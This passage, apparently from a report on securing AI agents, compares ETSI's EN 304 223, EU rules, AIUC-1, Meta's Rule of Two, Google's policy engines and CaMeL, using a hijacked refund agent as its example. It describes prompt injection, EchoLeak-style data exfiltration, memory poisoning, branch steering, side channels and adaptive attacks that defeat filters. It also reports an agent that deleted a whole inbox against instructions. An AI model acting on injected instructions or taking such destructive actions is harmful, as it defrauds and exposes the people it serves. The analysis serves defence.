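NIST has not yet published a draft of its control overlay for agents, but Europe already has a finished security standard for AI systems in general. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), usually known by its number, EN 304 223, sets minimum requirements for anyone who builds or runs such a system. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies the European Union recognises as makers of European standards. It adopted the text on 8 December 2025 and announced it on 14 January 2026 (ETSI, 2026).

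The standard began as a British code of practice. Hall, who works at the UK's technology ministry, explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the ministry wrote the code with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and then submitted it to Europe's national standards bodies. Only some provisions of the resulting standard are the "clear, testable requirements" Hall describes.

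### Principles, roles and the word "shall"

ETSI groups 13 principles into five phases of a system's life. Under them are 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a system has to meet to comply, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must". Counting every provision that contains at least one "shall" gives 49 of the 72:

| Phase | Principle | Provisions with a "shall" |
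|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 of 5 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function and performance | 8 of 9 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 of 7 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 of 5 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 of 7 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 of 6 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 of 6 |
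| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 of 6 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 of 6 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 of 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 of 4 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 of 4 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 of 2 |

Human responsibility, testing and monitoring have the fewest requirements. This may be tolerable for a system that only produces text, but these areas matter most once a system can move money.

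Most duties fall on three roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, a System Operator deploys and maintains it, and a Data Custodian controls the data it uses. The shop holds all three, because it built the refund agent, runs it and controls the customer records. The company that trained the underlying model is also a Developer. The other two groups are End-users and affected entities. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means indirectly affected.

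ETSI's rule for warning End-users makes more sense for employees who use an assistant at work than for the shop's customers, who are arguably End-users too. Developers who find a threat they can't resolve have to tell the System Operator, who has to tell End-users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the shop would have to warn all its customers, including the attacker, that hidden text in an email can mislead its agent. ETSI also recommends that the warning describe the risk in detail.

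### Four provisions applied to the refund agent

Provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system's access to other systems is "only provided as required for functionality" and that someone has assessed the risk. The shop could show an inspector a list of everything the refund agent's credential can access, with a reason and a risk assessment for each item. The inspector could try the credential on something outside the list. The word "functionality" leaves the same loophole as NIST's general control on least privilege, because the shop can define the agent's function broadly enough to cover every customer's record. A credential that never expires would also meet the provision.

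Provision 5.1.3-1 covers threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. It makes threat analysis and risk management mandatory, but only recommends regular reviews and attention to attacks specific to AI. ETSI's examples of such attacks are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring details of the training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data). The malicious email is not among these examples, although ETSI's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection. Good evidence would be a dated document that describes the email attack and names a control for it. A related provision requires the threats to be reassessed whenever a setting changes, so an inspector could check whether the shop updated the document when it last raised the agent's refund limit. But operators choose their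 controls partly by cost and "corporate risk tolerance", so a shop that decided to accept fraudulent refunds could still comply.

Provision 5.1.4-1 recommends human oversight. Provision 5.1.4-3 makes it a requirement only "where human oversight is a risk control", in which case the Developer or System Operator must build, verify and maintain technical measures that make it work. The shop relies on a person to approve refunds above $200, so it would need a test record showing that the system holds a $350 refund until someone approves it. Perversely, a shop that never claimed to have human oversight would have less to prove.

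Provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to "log system and user actions" for purposes that include incident investigations. A log is of little use for investigating the twelve fraudulent refunds if it doesn't show which email led to each one, but the provision doesn't specify what each entry must contain. It also doesn't require the operator to prevent the agent from accessing the log. Analysing the logs for anomalies is recommended ("should") rather than required, so the shop could record all twelve refunds without reviewing them and still comply.

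One mandatory provision requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This seems impossible to meet if read literally, because nobody knows how to make a language model do that reliably. ETSI acknowledges that higher risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. The shop's best argument is that the "system" includes the code that checks each refund, so the system can withstand the email even when the model doesn't.

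### What a general baseline omits

None of the provisions mentions agents. The permissions provision applies to each system separately, so it doesn't limit the authority one agent passes to another or require a link back to the customer's case.

ETSI's baseline only partly covers tools. An organization must assess a third-party tool's risks before installing it, but the baseline doesn't address agents that pick up new tools while running, and it doesn't require a check on each tool call. The phrase "least privilege" appears once, in a provision about the environments where developers build and tune models.

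Persistent memory is the clearest gap. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into *training* datasets, so a false note about a "standing refund agreement" in the refund agent's memory would not count. The nearest requirement is to check and sanitise data and inputs "when designing the model", which is too early to catch a note the agent writes months later. ETSI also recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, which would help the shop remove the note after finding it. No provision requires a way to stop the system quickly.

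### Work on the gaps

ETSI has started to talk about agents but doesn't appear to have published a standard for them. Its follow-up report on generative AI, TR 104 159, covers deepfakes, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright. The four documents shown in July 2026 on *TC SAI*, the page of ETSI's AI security committee, concern computing platforms, incident reporting and harm from generative AI. The committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, was scheduled to explain at an ETSI (2026) conference why agents are "a new dimension for standards to address". ETSI (2026) scheduled another talk by him in October on EN 304 223 as the baseline for agentic AI, which suggests ETSI intends to build on the existing text.

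The other two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are even less able to take on a new project. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), they are consulting on the AI proposals that the European Commission requested and have postponed all other new ones until they finish.

One of the requested standards, CEN and CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while running, which would probably cover the false note. But its contents list shows five clauses on data poisoning, from prevention to control, and only about a page on threats to generative AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft gives the example of an email assistant that needs only permission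 to read messages, not to send or delete them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, has the project closest to a standard for agents. *Security framework and technical requirements for autonomous AI agents* has the backing of three Chinese telecoms operators, the manufacturer ZTE and the Korean research institute ETRI, and lists ETSI, CEN and CENELEC as liaisons. The ITU expects to finish it in late 2028.

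### How a European standard gains force

As an ordinary European standard, EN 304 223 is voluntary for companies unless a contract or law requires it. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Hall expects organisations to cite it in procurement and supplier requirements. A small vendor that wants to sell to a government department may then have little choice but to follow it.

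A harmonised standard has legal weight. The European Commission requests it to support a particular law and, once it is finished, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators presume the provider's product meets the legal requirements the standard covers and have to show otherwise if they disagree.

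EN 304 223 doesn't give this presumption. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under "Directives or regulations". ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as "positioned to support implementation" of the EU AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, and ETSI has mapped the standard to the Act. A buyer could wrongly conclude from this that following the standard satisfies the Act.

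prEN 18282 is the candidate for a harmonised standard on cybersecurity. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the German public consultation. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allow AI standards to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, a request for more detail on agents would have to wait for the second edition.

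### Article 15 applied to agents

The law behind prEN 18282 is Article 15 of the AI Act. Its fifth paragraph requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The malicious email is such an attempt, but the refund agent isn't a high-risk system. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act classifies a system by its use, whatever its architecture. A customer service agent that processes refunds mainly has to meet transparency duties, along with data protection law. It would become high-risk if it played a part in credit or insurance decisions, for instance by judging whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

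For high-risk agents, Nannini and colleagues derive three requirements from Article 15. The agent's actions must not exceed the access rights of the user making the request, the limits must work at a level the model can't get around, and developers must constrain open-ended powers such as running arbitrary code. If the agent shouldn't delete files, for example, its tools should have no delete function. This reading is sensible but unofficial, since the law doesn't mention agents and, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on them.

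The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. No provider has to meet Article 15 before the first of these dates.

### AIUC-1, a private certificate for agents

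Compliance with EN 304 223 can go out of date quickly if a supplier changes the model. In January, ETSI (2026) published a separate specification for continuous assessment, saying that one-off audits were no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing. AIUC-1, a private scheme specifically for agents, already repeats its tests on a fixed timetable.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service. An auditor reviews the vendor's controls once a year, and technical testing takes place at least every quarter. According to Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, the auditor examines the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate.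 ETSI recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them. Requirement D003, as listed in *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, is to restrict unsafe tool calls, which EN 304 223 doesn't mention.

A test like this would probably include something like the malicious email, and a failure would be much more informative than a gap in the paperwork. A pass is harder to interpret, because the refund agent reads about 90,000 emails a quarter and an attacker needs only one to work.

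The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC's own position is more awkward. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified unsafe agents. That does give AIUC a reason to be strict, but only about losses the policy covers. If the policy excluded data breaches, for example, AIUC would not have to pay a claim when customers' addresses leaked.

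AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If the shop bought its refund agent from a vendor that had certified a version without the payment tool, the shop would learn almost nothing about refunds from the certificate.

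## Meta's rule against combining three powers

AIUC-1 tests whether attacks on an agent succeed. Meta's blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (31 October 2025) assumes that some malicious text will eventually succeed and limits what the agent can do when that happens. A developer can apply the rule before building or testing anything.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within one session:

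- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (for example by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally

A new session starts with a fresh context window, which no longer contains the earlier text. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, it must not operate autonomously and needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

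Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam email contains instructions for the bot to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to stop this. The bot could read only emails from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could work in a test environment without private data. Or it could send emails only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The first option can still fail, because a friend can forward a malicious message or lose control of their account.

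### The two earlier rules

Meta took the name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's rule, which Willison (2025) dates to 2019, lets engineers combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*The Rule Of 2*, *Chromium Docs*). If a program is written in an unsafe language such as C++, a malformed image can corrupt its memory and let an attacker take control. Engineers can avoid this by using a safer language such as Rust, running the code in a sandbox, or accepting only data whose source they can verify cryptographically.

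The other source is the "lethal trifecta", which the software developer Simon Willison described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the agent's means of sending data out, but users who connect their own tools have no vendor to do this.

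The trifecta covers only data theft. The refund agent can't write to customers, so an assessor using the trifecta might approve it and miss the twelve fraudulent refunds. Meta's third property includes changing state, so it covers the refunds. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised this addition and called the rule the best practical advice available while developers have no reliable defence against prompt injection.

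Meta's rule is also more permissive than Chromium's in one respect. Hostile input can take control of a language model, much as it can take control of a program written in an unsafe language, but developers have no safe model to switch to. By Chromium's logic, an agent that reads strangers' emails should therefore have low privilege. Meta's rule splits privilege into access and the power to act, and allows such an agent only one of them.

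### The eight combinations

Three properties give eight combinations, and Meta excludes only the last one below:

| Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Power to act | Example | Allowed without supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Drafts product descriptions from the shop's own notes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Summarises public reviews | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Summarises sales figures for a manager | Yes |
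| No | No | Yes | Runs the shop's own test scripts in a sandbox | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Reads an email and the customer's record, then suggests a refund | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Researches suppliers online in a browser without saved logins | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Applies a manager's price changes to the shop's database | Yes |
| **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **The refund agent** | **No** |

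### Three redesigns of the refund agent

To remove untrusted input, the shop could replace email with a form. Customers would sign in, select an order and pick a reason from a list, so their requests would contain no text they had written. The shop would also have to hide free text in the customer records, such as delivery notes, because an attacker could put instructions there. The shop probably used a language model mainly so that customers could explain unusual problems in their own words. The form would prevent that, and ordinary software could handle the remaining requests.

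Without sensitive access, the agent couldn't use the customer records or the payment account. It could still read emails, sort them into queues and, if the shop gave it a way to reply, send general answers about the returns policy. It couldn't tell a customer where a parcel is or issue a refund.

Removing the power to act would preserve the most. As in the Singapore example, the agent would only suggest refunds and an employee would decide whether to pay them, so customers would wait longer for their money.

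Meta's exception for "another reliable means of validation" may offer a fourth option. The agent keeps all three properties, but the refund service from the earlier examples checks every payment against the order record and the account's $200 limit. Meta doesn't define "reliable", but a check that never reads the email would probably qualify. The check would have to cover everything the agent can send. If each refund included a free-text note, a malicious email could make the agent put another customer's address in it, and a check on the amount alone would let the note through.

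### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data, and that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts as the second property, so an agent without that property can act only in places that don't matter for its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

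Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose an agent reads public comments and writes posts for the shop's social media account. It has no private data, so a developer might count only two of the three properties. But an attacker could make it post insults under the shop's name, so by Ayzenberg's definition the account is a sensitive system and the agent has all three. The developer therefore has to ask whether it would matter if a stranger could write to each system.

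A developer can also overlook an agent's ability to communicate externally, for example when the agent only answers its own user. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which an email told the assistant to put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's software fetched the image, it sent the data to the attacker.

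Dongol uses the same attack to show that leaks and hijacked actions are separate failures. The attack leaked data without making Copilot do anything unusual, since Copilot normally places images in its answers. Conversely, an assistant that replies to every email with its user's calendar could be tricked into replying twice, which reveals nothing new but is still an action nobody requested. Meta's third property covers both communication and state changes, so a developer who removes it has to block both.

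An agent with untrusted input and sensitive access can also pass an attacker's false claims to a person who acts on its output. OWASP calls this human-agent trust exploitation. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection, but that label seems too mild if an employee pays out $2,280 because of it.

An agent that can access sensitive data or systems and take actions can cause damage by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't cover mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and that it should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

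### Properties that change during a session

Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another within a session, if the switch breaks the path from malicious input to sensitive access to harmful action. An agent could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web text stays in the agent's context. If the agent regained the ability to communicate, an instruction in that text could still make it send out the internal data.

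A fresh session removes that text only if the agent carries nothing over. In the earlier example, an email plants a false note on Monday. Suppose Monday's session can read emails but not issue refunds, and Thursday's session issues refunds from the notes without opening any email. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, but Thursday's has all three because it reads the false note. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes such memory poisoning attacks. The shop would therefore have to treat the agent's own notes as untrusted input, which isn't obvious from the wording of Meta's rule.

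A finer approach tracks individual data rather than the whole session. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any tool call that would send it to an unauthorised destination. This would protect customers' addresses, but it wouldn't stop a fraudulent refund, which needs no secret data. Blocking everything from untrusted sources would also block legitimate tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), for example, a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The payment tool needs this untrusted text, just as the refund agent needs the order number from the customer's email.

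### Approval fatigue

Like NIST, Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also says that approval can be "disruptive or ineffective" for agents that work in the background.

If 300 of the refund agent's 1,000 daily emails led to a suggested refund, and a proper check took two minutes, the checks would take ten hours a day. A single employee would have to hurry, and after hundreds of genuine refunds would probably expect the next one to be genuine too. This approval fatigue helps an attacker without any extra effort on their part, since the fraudulent request looks like all the others. The shop could send the employee fewer requests by letting the refund service approve cases with a confirmed return.

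Personal agents have the same problem, and the people reviewing their actions have less expertise. Writing about OpenAI's Atlas browser, Willison said that leaving security decisions to users is unfair to almost all of them. Some products now require approval less often. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that in 2026 auto mode, which spares users from approving each action, became the default in Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code on three subscription plans. Under Meta's rule, whatever replaces the person would have to be reliable. Meta is researching agents that supervise other agents, though one malicious email could fool both the supervisor and the agent it supervises.

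### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant from Singapore's case study, normally has all three properties. The Austrian engineer Peter Steinberger launched it in late 2025 as Clawdbot. By late February 2026, more than 200,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred, or bookmarked, the project, according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026). OpenClaw connects to over 20 messaging services, browses the web, runs commands, and reads and changes files. It runs directly on the user's computer, with the same disk access as the user. Strangers who message it need a pairing code, but this doesn't keep out malicious text on web pages.

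Ying and colleagues sort OpenClaw's weaknesses into three groups: the model's reasoning, the software that runs its tools, and the protection of data and passwords. They rely largely on press coverage and reports from security companies. Xu and Chen review the research literature and add a scenario in which a malicious instruction in a file causes the agent to run a harmful command. The instruction remains in the agent's stored files and runs again on a schedule. They call the scenario plausible but don't report that anyone has carried it out.

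Meta's rule would have helped against some of the problems in the two studies:

| Problem | Would the rule have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page tells the agent to upload a local file | Yes, if the agent lacked one of the properties or a person refused the upload |
| An attacker gets the agent to read a secret key, compress it and send it out | Yes, though a person who approves each step separately may miss the pattern |
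| A false preference in memory triggers harmful actions later | Only if the user treats memory as untrusted input |
| Add-ons ("skills") contain hidden instructions or malware | Partly. The rule limits what the instructions can achieve, but malware can run without the model's involvement |
| A flaw in OpenClaw's control software lets a malicious link steal login tokens | No. This is a conventional software flaw |
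| The agent stores passwords and keys in unencrypted files | No, if an intruder gets into the computer by another route |
| An attacker drives the agent into repeated tool calls, using up to nine times the normal amount of paid text processing | No. The attack needs neither sensitive data nor the power to change anything |

The best-known incident involved no attacker. A user had told OpenClaw not to delete any emails, but the agent lost the instruction when it compressed its context while working through a very long thread. It then deleted the entire inbox. Meta's rule would have required supervision because an inbox contains strangers' messages, and a person asked to approve the deletion would presumably have refused. But the rule would have allowed an agent that read only trusted emails to work unsupervised, and that agent could have made the same mistake. A credential without permission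 to delete would have protected the inbox whether or not the emails were trusted, just as it would have protected the wiped production database.

Following the rule would remove much of OpenClaw's appeal, since people use it to read their messages, look things up in their files and act on the results without being asked each time. Ying and colleagues propose a different defence, combining sandboxes, checks on add-ons and monitoring of the agent's plans and actions. They describe it as a theoretical blueprint and report no test results. Research on long-running agents is also limited. Of the 19 representative studies that Xu and Chen compare, 13 mainly concern the agent's input or its tools, and only two mainly concern its memory.

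## How Google and CaMeL enforce rules outside the model

Meta's rule lets an agent combine all three powers if a person or "another reliable means of validation" checks its actions. Google has worked on two such means. Its general approach to agent security, from May 2025, puts ordinary code between the agent and its tools. CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, also keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

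### Two risks and three principles

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) name two main risks in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*. Rogue actions are things an agent does that are unintended, harmful or against policy. Sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorised release of private information. Prompt injection can cause both, but rogue actions also happen without an attacker. An agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" may choose the wrong Mike, and an agent that misreads the buttons on a website may buy something by accident. Data theft often takes several steps, in which the attacker gets the agent to look up private information and then put it somewhere visible, such as a web address or the note attached to a code change.

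Because these categories describe harms, the twelve fraudulent refunds clearly belong under rogue actions, whereas OWASP's list has at least three places for them. The division isn't perfect, since the email to the wrong Mike is both a rogue action and a disclosure. Nor does the category help the shop decide what to fix. For that, Díaz and colleagues offer three principles:

- Agents must have well-defined human controllers. The system has to distinguish its controllers' instructions from all other text, and ask for confirmation before it does anything critical or irreversible.
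- Agents' powers must have limits, and the limits should change with the task. An agent that is helping with creative writing shouldn't be able to delete files, even if it needs that power for other jobs.
- Agents' actions and planning must be observable. The log should cover inputs, tool calls and outputs, and developers should mark each action as read-only or state-changing so that security software can treat the two differently.

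Under the first principle, the refund agent's controller is the shop, so a customer's email is data, even when it is phrased as a request. The second principle is more demanding than least privilege as many companies apply it, because the agent's permissions change from task to task instead of being set once. The principle itself is hard to disagree with, and the blog Shostack + Friends makes fun of Google for announcing it.

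### Policy engines and model-based defences

Google's first layer of defence is a policy engine, ordinary code that intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In one example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. The engine can also base decisions on earlier steps, for instance by stopping an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has read data from a suspicious source. OWASP's Agent Control Standard defines a message format for these checks.

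If the purchase rule were applied to refunds, it would hold each of the attacker's twelve requests for $190 until an employee confirmed it. But an attacker who had bought items at $95 would get every refund without confirmation, unless the shop's rule also added up earlier refunds on the account. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive rules for a large range of actions are hard to write, and that a simple rule can't take much context into account. For example, an agent that sends an email after reading a document may be doing what the user asked or stealing data.

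The second layer uses AI models to make up for this. Developers train the agent's model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Smaller "guard models" check the agent's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, and another model can estimate whether a plan is likely to end badly. These defences can catch an attack that no rule anticipated, but a new kind of attack can still get past them, and their failures are hard to predict. Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

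Google has since applied the approach elsewhere. Its Chrome browser combines deterministic defences with a "user alignment critic", a separate model that vets the agent's actions. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an open-source agent for customer support and returns, similar to the refund agent. Its design assumes that an attacker could manipulate the model, so safeguards outside the model verify its actions. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) published a framework for policymakers that also covers systems of several agents.

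### Why a filter cannot be a minimum requirement

A minimum requirement has to hold against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a guard model misses 1% of malicious emails, and each attempt is independent of the others. The guard catches any one email with a probability of 99%, and 100 emails in a row with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

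1 − (1 − p)^k

Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks one email will probably block an exact copy, so sending the same email 100 times may achieve little. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The 63% is only an illustration, but it shows why a 1% failure rate is a poor defence when each attempt takes only an email.

Verifying that a filter is good enough would also be very hard. If the shop wanted at most a 1% chance of a successful attack over 10,000 malicious emails, the filter could miss only about one in a million. To establish that with 95% confidence from tests alone, the shop would have to run about three million attacks without one succeeding, and start again whenever the model changed. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like those tested. By contrast, an inspector can check the refund service's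 rule by reading a page of code and requesting a few refunds.

Filters are still useful. One that catches 99% of attacks leaves far fewer for the refund service to refuse, and it may catch an attack that the rules allow. But the shop can't promise an inspector that the filter will stop every malicious email.

### Attack success rates in tests

Many published success rates come from AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: office work with email and files, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. In each test the agent receives a legitimate task and has to read data that contain an attack. Researchers record whether the agent finished its task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) counts 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attack goals. Pairing them within each setting gives 949 tests,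 though some researchers use a smaller set of 629.

In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much the results depend on the attacker. The strongest existing attack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time in the office setting, while new attacks that specialists developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. CAISI also repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to nearly 100% if every goal had the same 57% chance on each independent attempt, but CAISI found large differences between the goals.

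Defences that looked strong have failed in the same way. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) brought the success rate against many published defences back above 90%. That result assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and a lot of computing power. *AutoDojo* tested a weaker attacker, who could see only whether an attempt had worked. The PIGuard filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Attacks also worked much more often when the user's request left the choice of action to whatever the agent read. This puts the refund agent at greater risk, because its standing task is to deal with whatever a customer's email asks for.

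Some newer models resist the fixed attacks much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models, at first without any added defence. The success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. The researchers calculate that the zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, which would give an attacker a 33% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. They also warn that, in large-scale tests, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

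A low attack success rate on AgentDojo isn't enough to distinguish a design that rules attacks out from a filter that recognises the attacks in the test. CaMeL's rate is zero or close to it, but so are those of some filters. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs, and none of the benchmark's attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. They concluded that these attacks were too weak and built stronger ones. Another filter of this type, *CommandSans*, cut the success rate on AgentDojo from 34% to 3%.

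### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Willison, whose earlier proposal CaMeL builds on, calls the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one stream the "original sin" of language models. CaMeL separates them by using two models and a program that runs between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, which has five steps:

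1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the outside data. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, isolated model. This model has no tools and returns its answer in a set form, such as an email address.
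4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. It also tracks which values were used to produce others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls the labels "capabilities". They describe data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which are tokens that grant access. The labels are necessary because separating the models protects only the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to the address in a colleague's latest email. An attacker who can alter that email can't add a step to the program but can change the address. The labels let the policy function block the agent from sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

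### The malicious email in CaMeL

To use CaMeL, the shop would first give the planning model a standing request, such as "Handle this email according to our refund policy." The model might then write a program like this, in simplified form:

```
email  = read_email(current)
order  = ask_isolated_model("Which order is this about?", email)
record = look_up(order)
if record.returned or record.delivery_failed:
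    refund(order, record.price)
```

The isolated model reads the email, including the hidden claim that a supervisor has approved the refunds. The claim may mislead the model, but the program takes only an order number from the model's output. The interpreter looks up that order, finds no return and no failed delivery, and ends the program without a refund. The program has no loop, so the attacker can't turn one refund into twelve.

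The planning model could also have written a worse program, in which the fourth line used the isolated model to check whether a supervisor had approved the refund. The isolated model would probably return yes, and the program would reach the refund call. The attacker would still get only one refund per email, but could send twelve emails. The policy function is needed here because it can apply the shop's usual refund check and deny the call, however bad the program is.

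The labels also let the shop require that the price and the payment card come from its own database, though it still has to accept the order number from the email. An emailed request to send the money to a "new card" would then fail, even if the customer had returned the parcel.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee in two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls its program allows, and the program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The second is that the operator's policy applies to every tool call. Together they give much firmer protection than a filter because they hold even if an attacker completely controls the isolated model.

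They leave several things uncovered:

- **The request itself.** CaMeL trusts the user. If a careless developer passed the customer's email to the planning model as the request, the attacker's text would help to write the program.
- **The choice between branches.** Untrusted data can decide which part of an existing program runs, as in the example of the supervisor's approval. Researchers call this branch steering.
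- **The content of messages.** An attacker may be able to change the text of an email that the agent was going to send anyway, and so mislead the person who reads it.
- **The quality of the policy.** If the policy allows a payment to anyone, the interpreter will make it.
- **Side channels.** Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number indicates. Anyone who can count the visits learns the number, though no message ever contained it.

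Tallam and Miller propose fixes for some of these gaps, such as screening the user's request and limiting loops that depend on secrets. They give little evidence for the fixes beyond brief mentions of internal tests, and screening requests brings back the weaknesses of a filter. The gap in the policy probably matters most for the shop, because only the shop can decide when a refund is due.

### The cost in unfinished tasks and tokens

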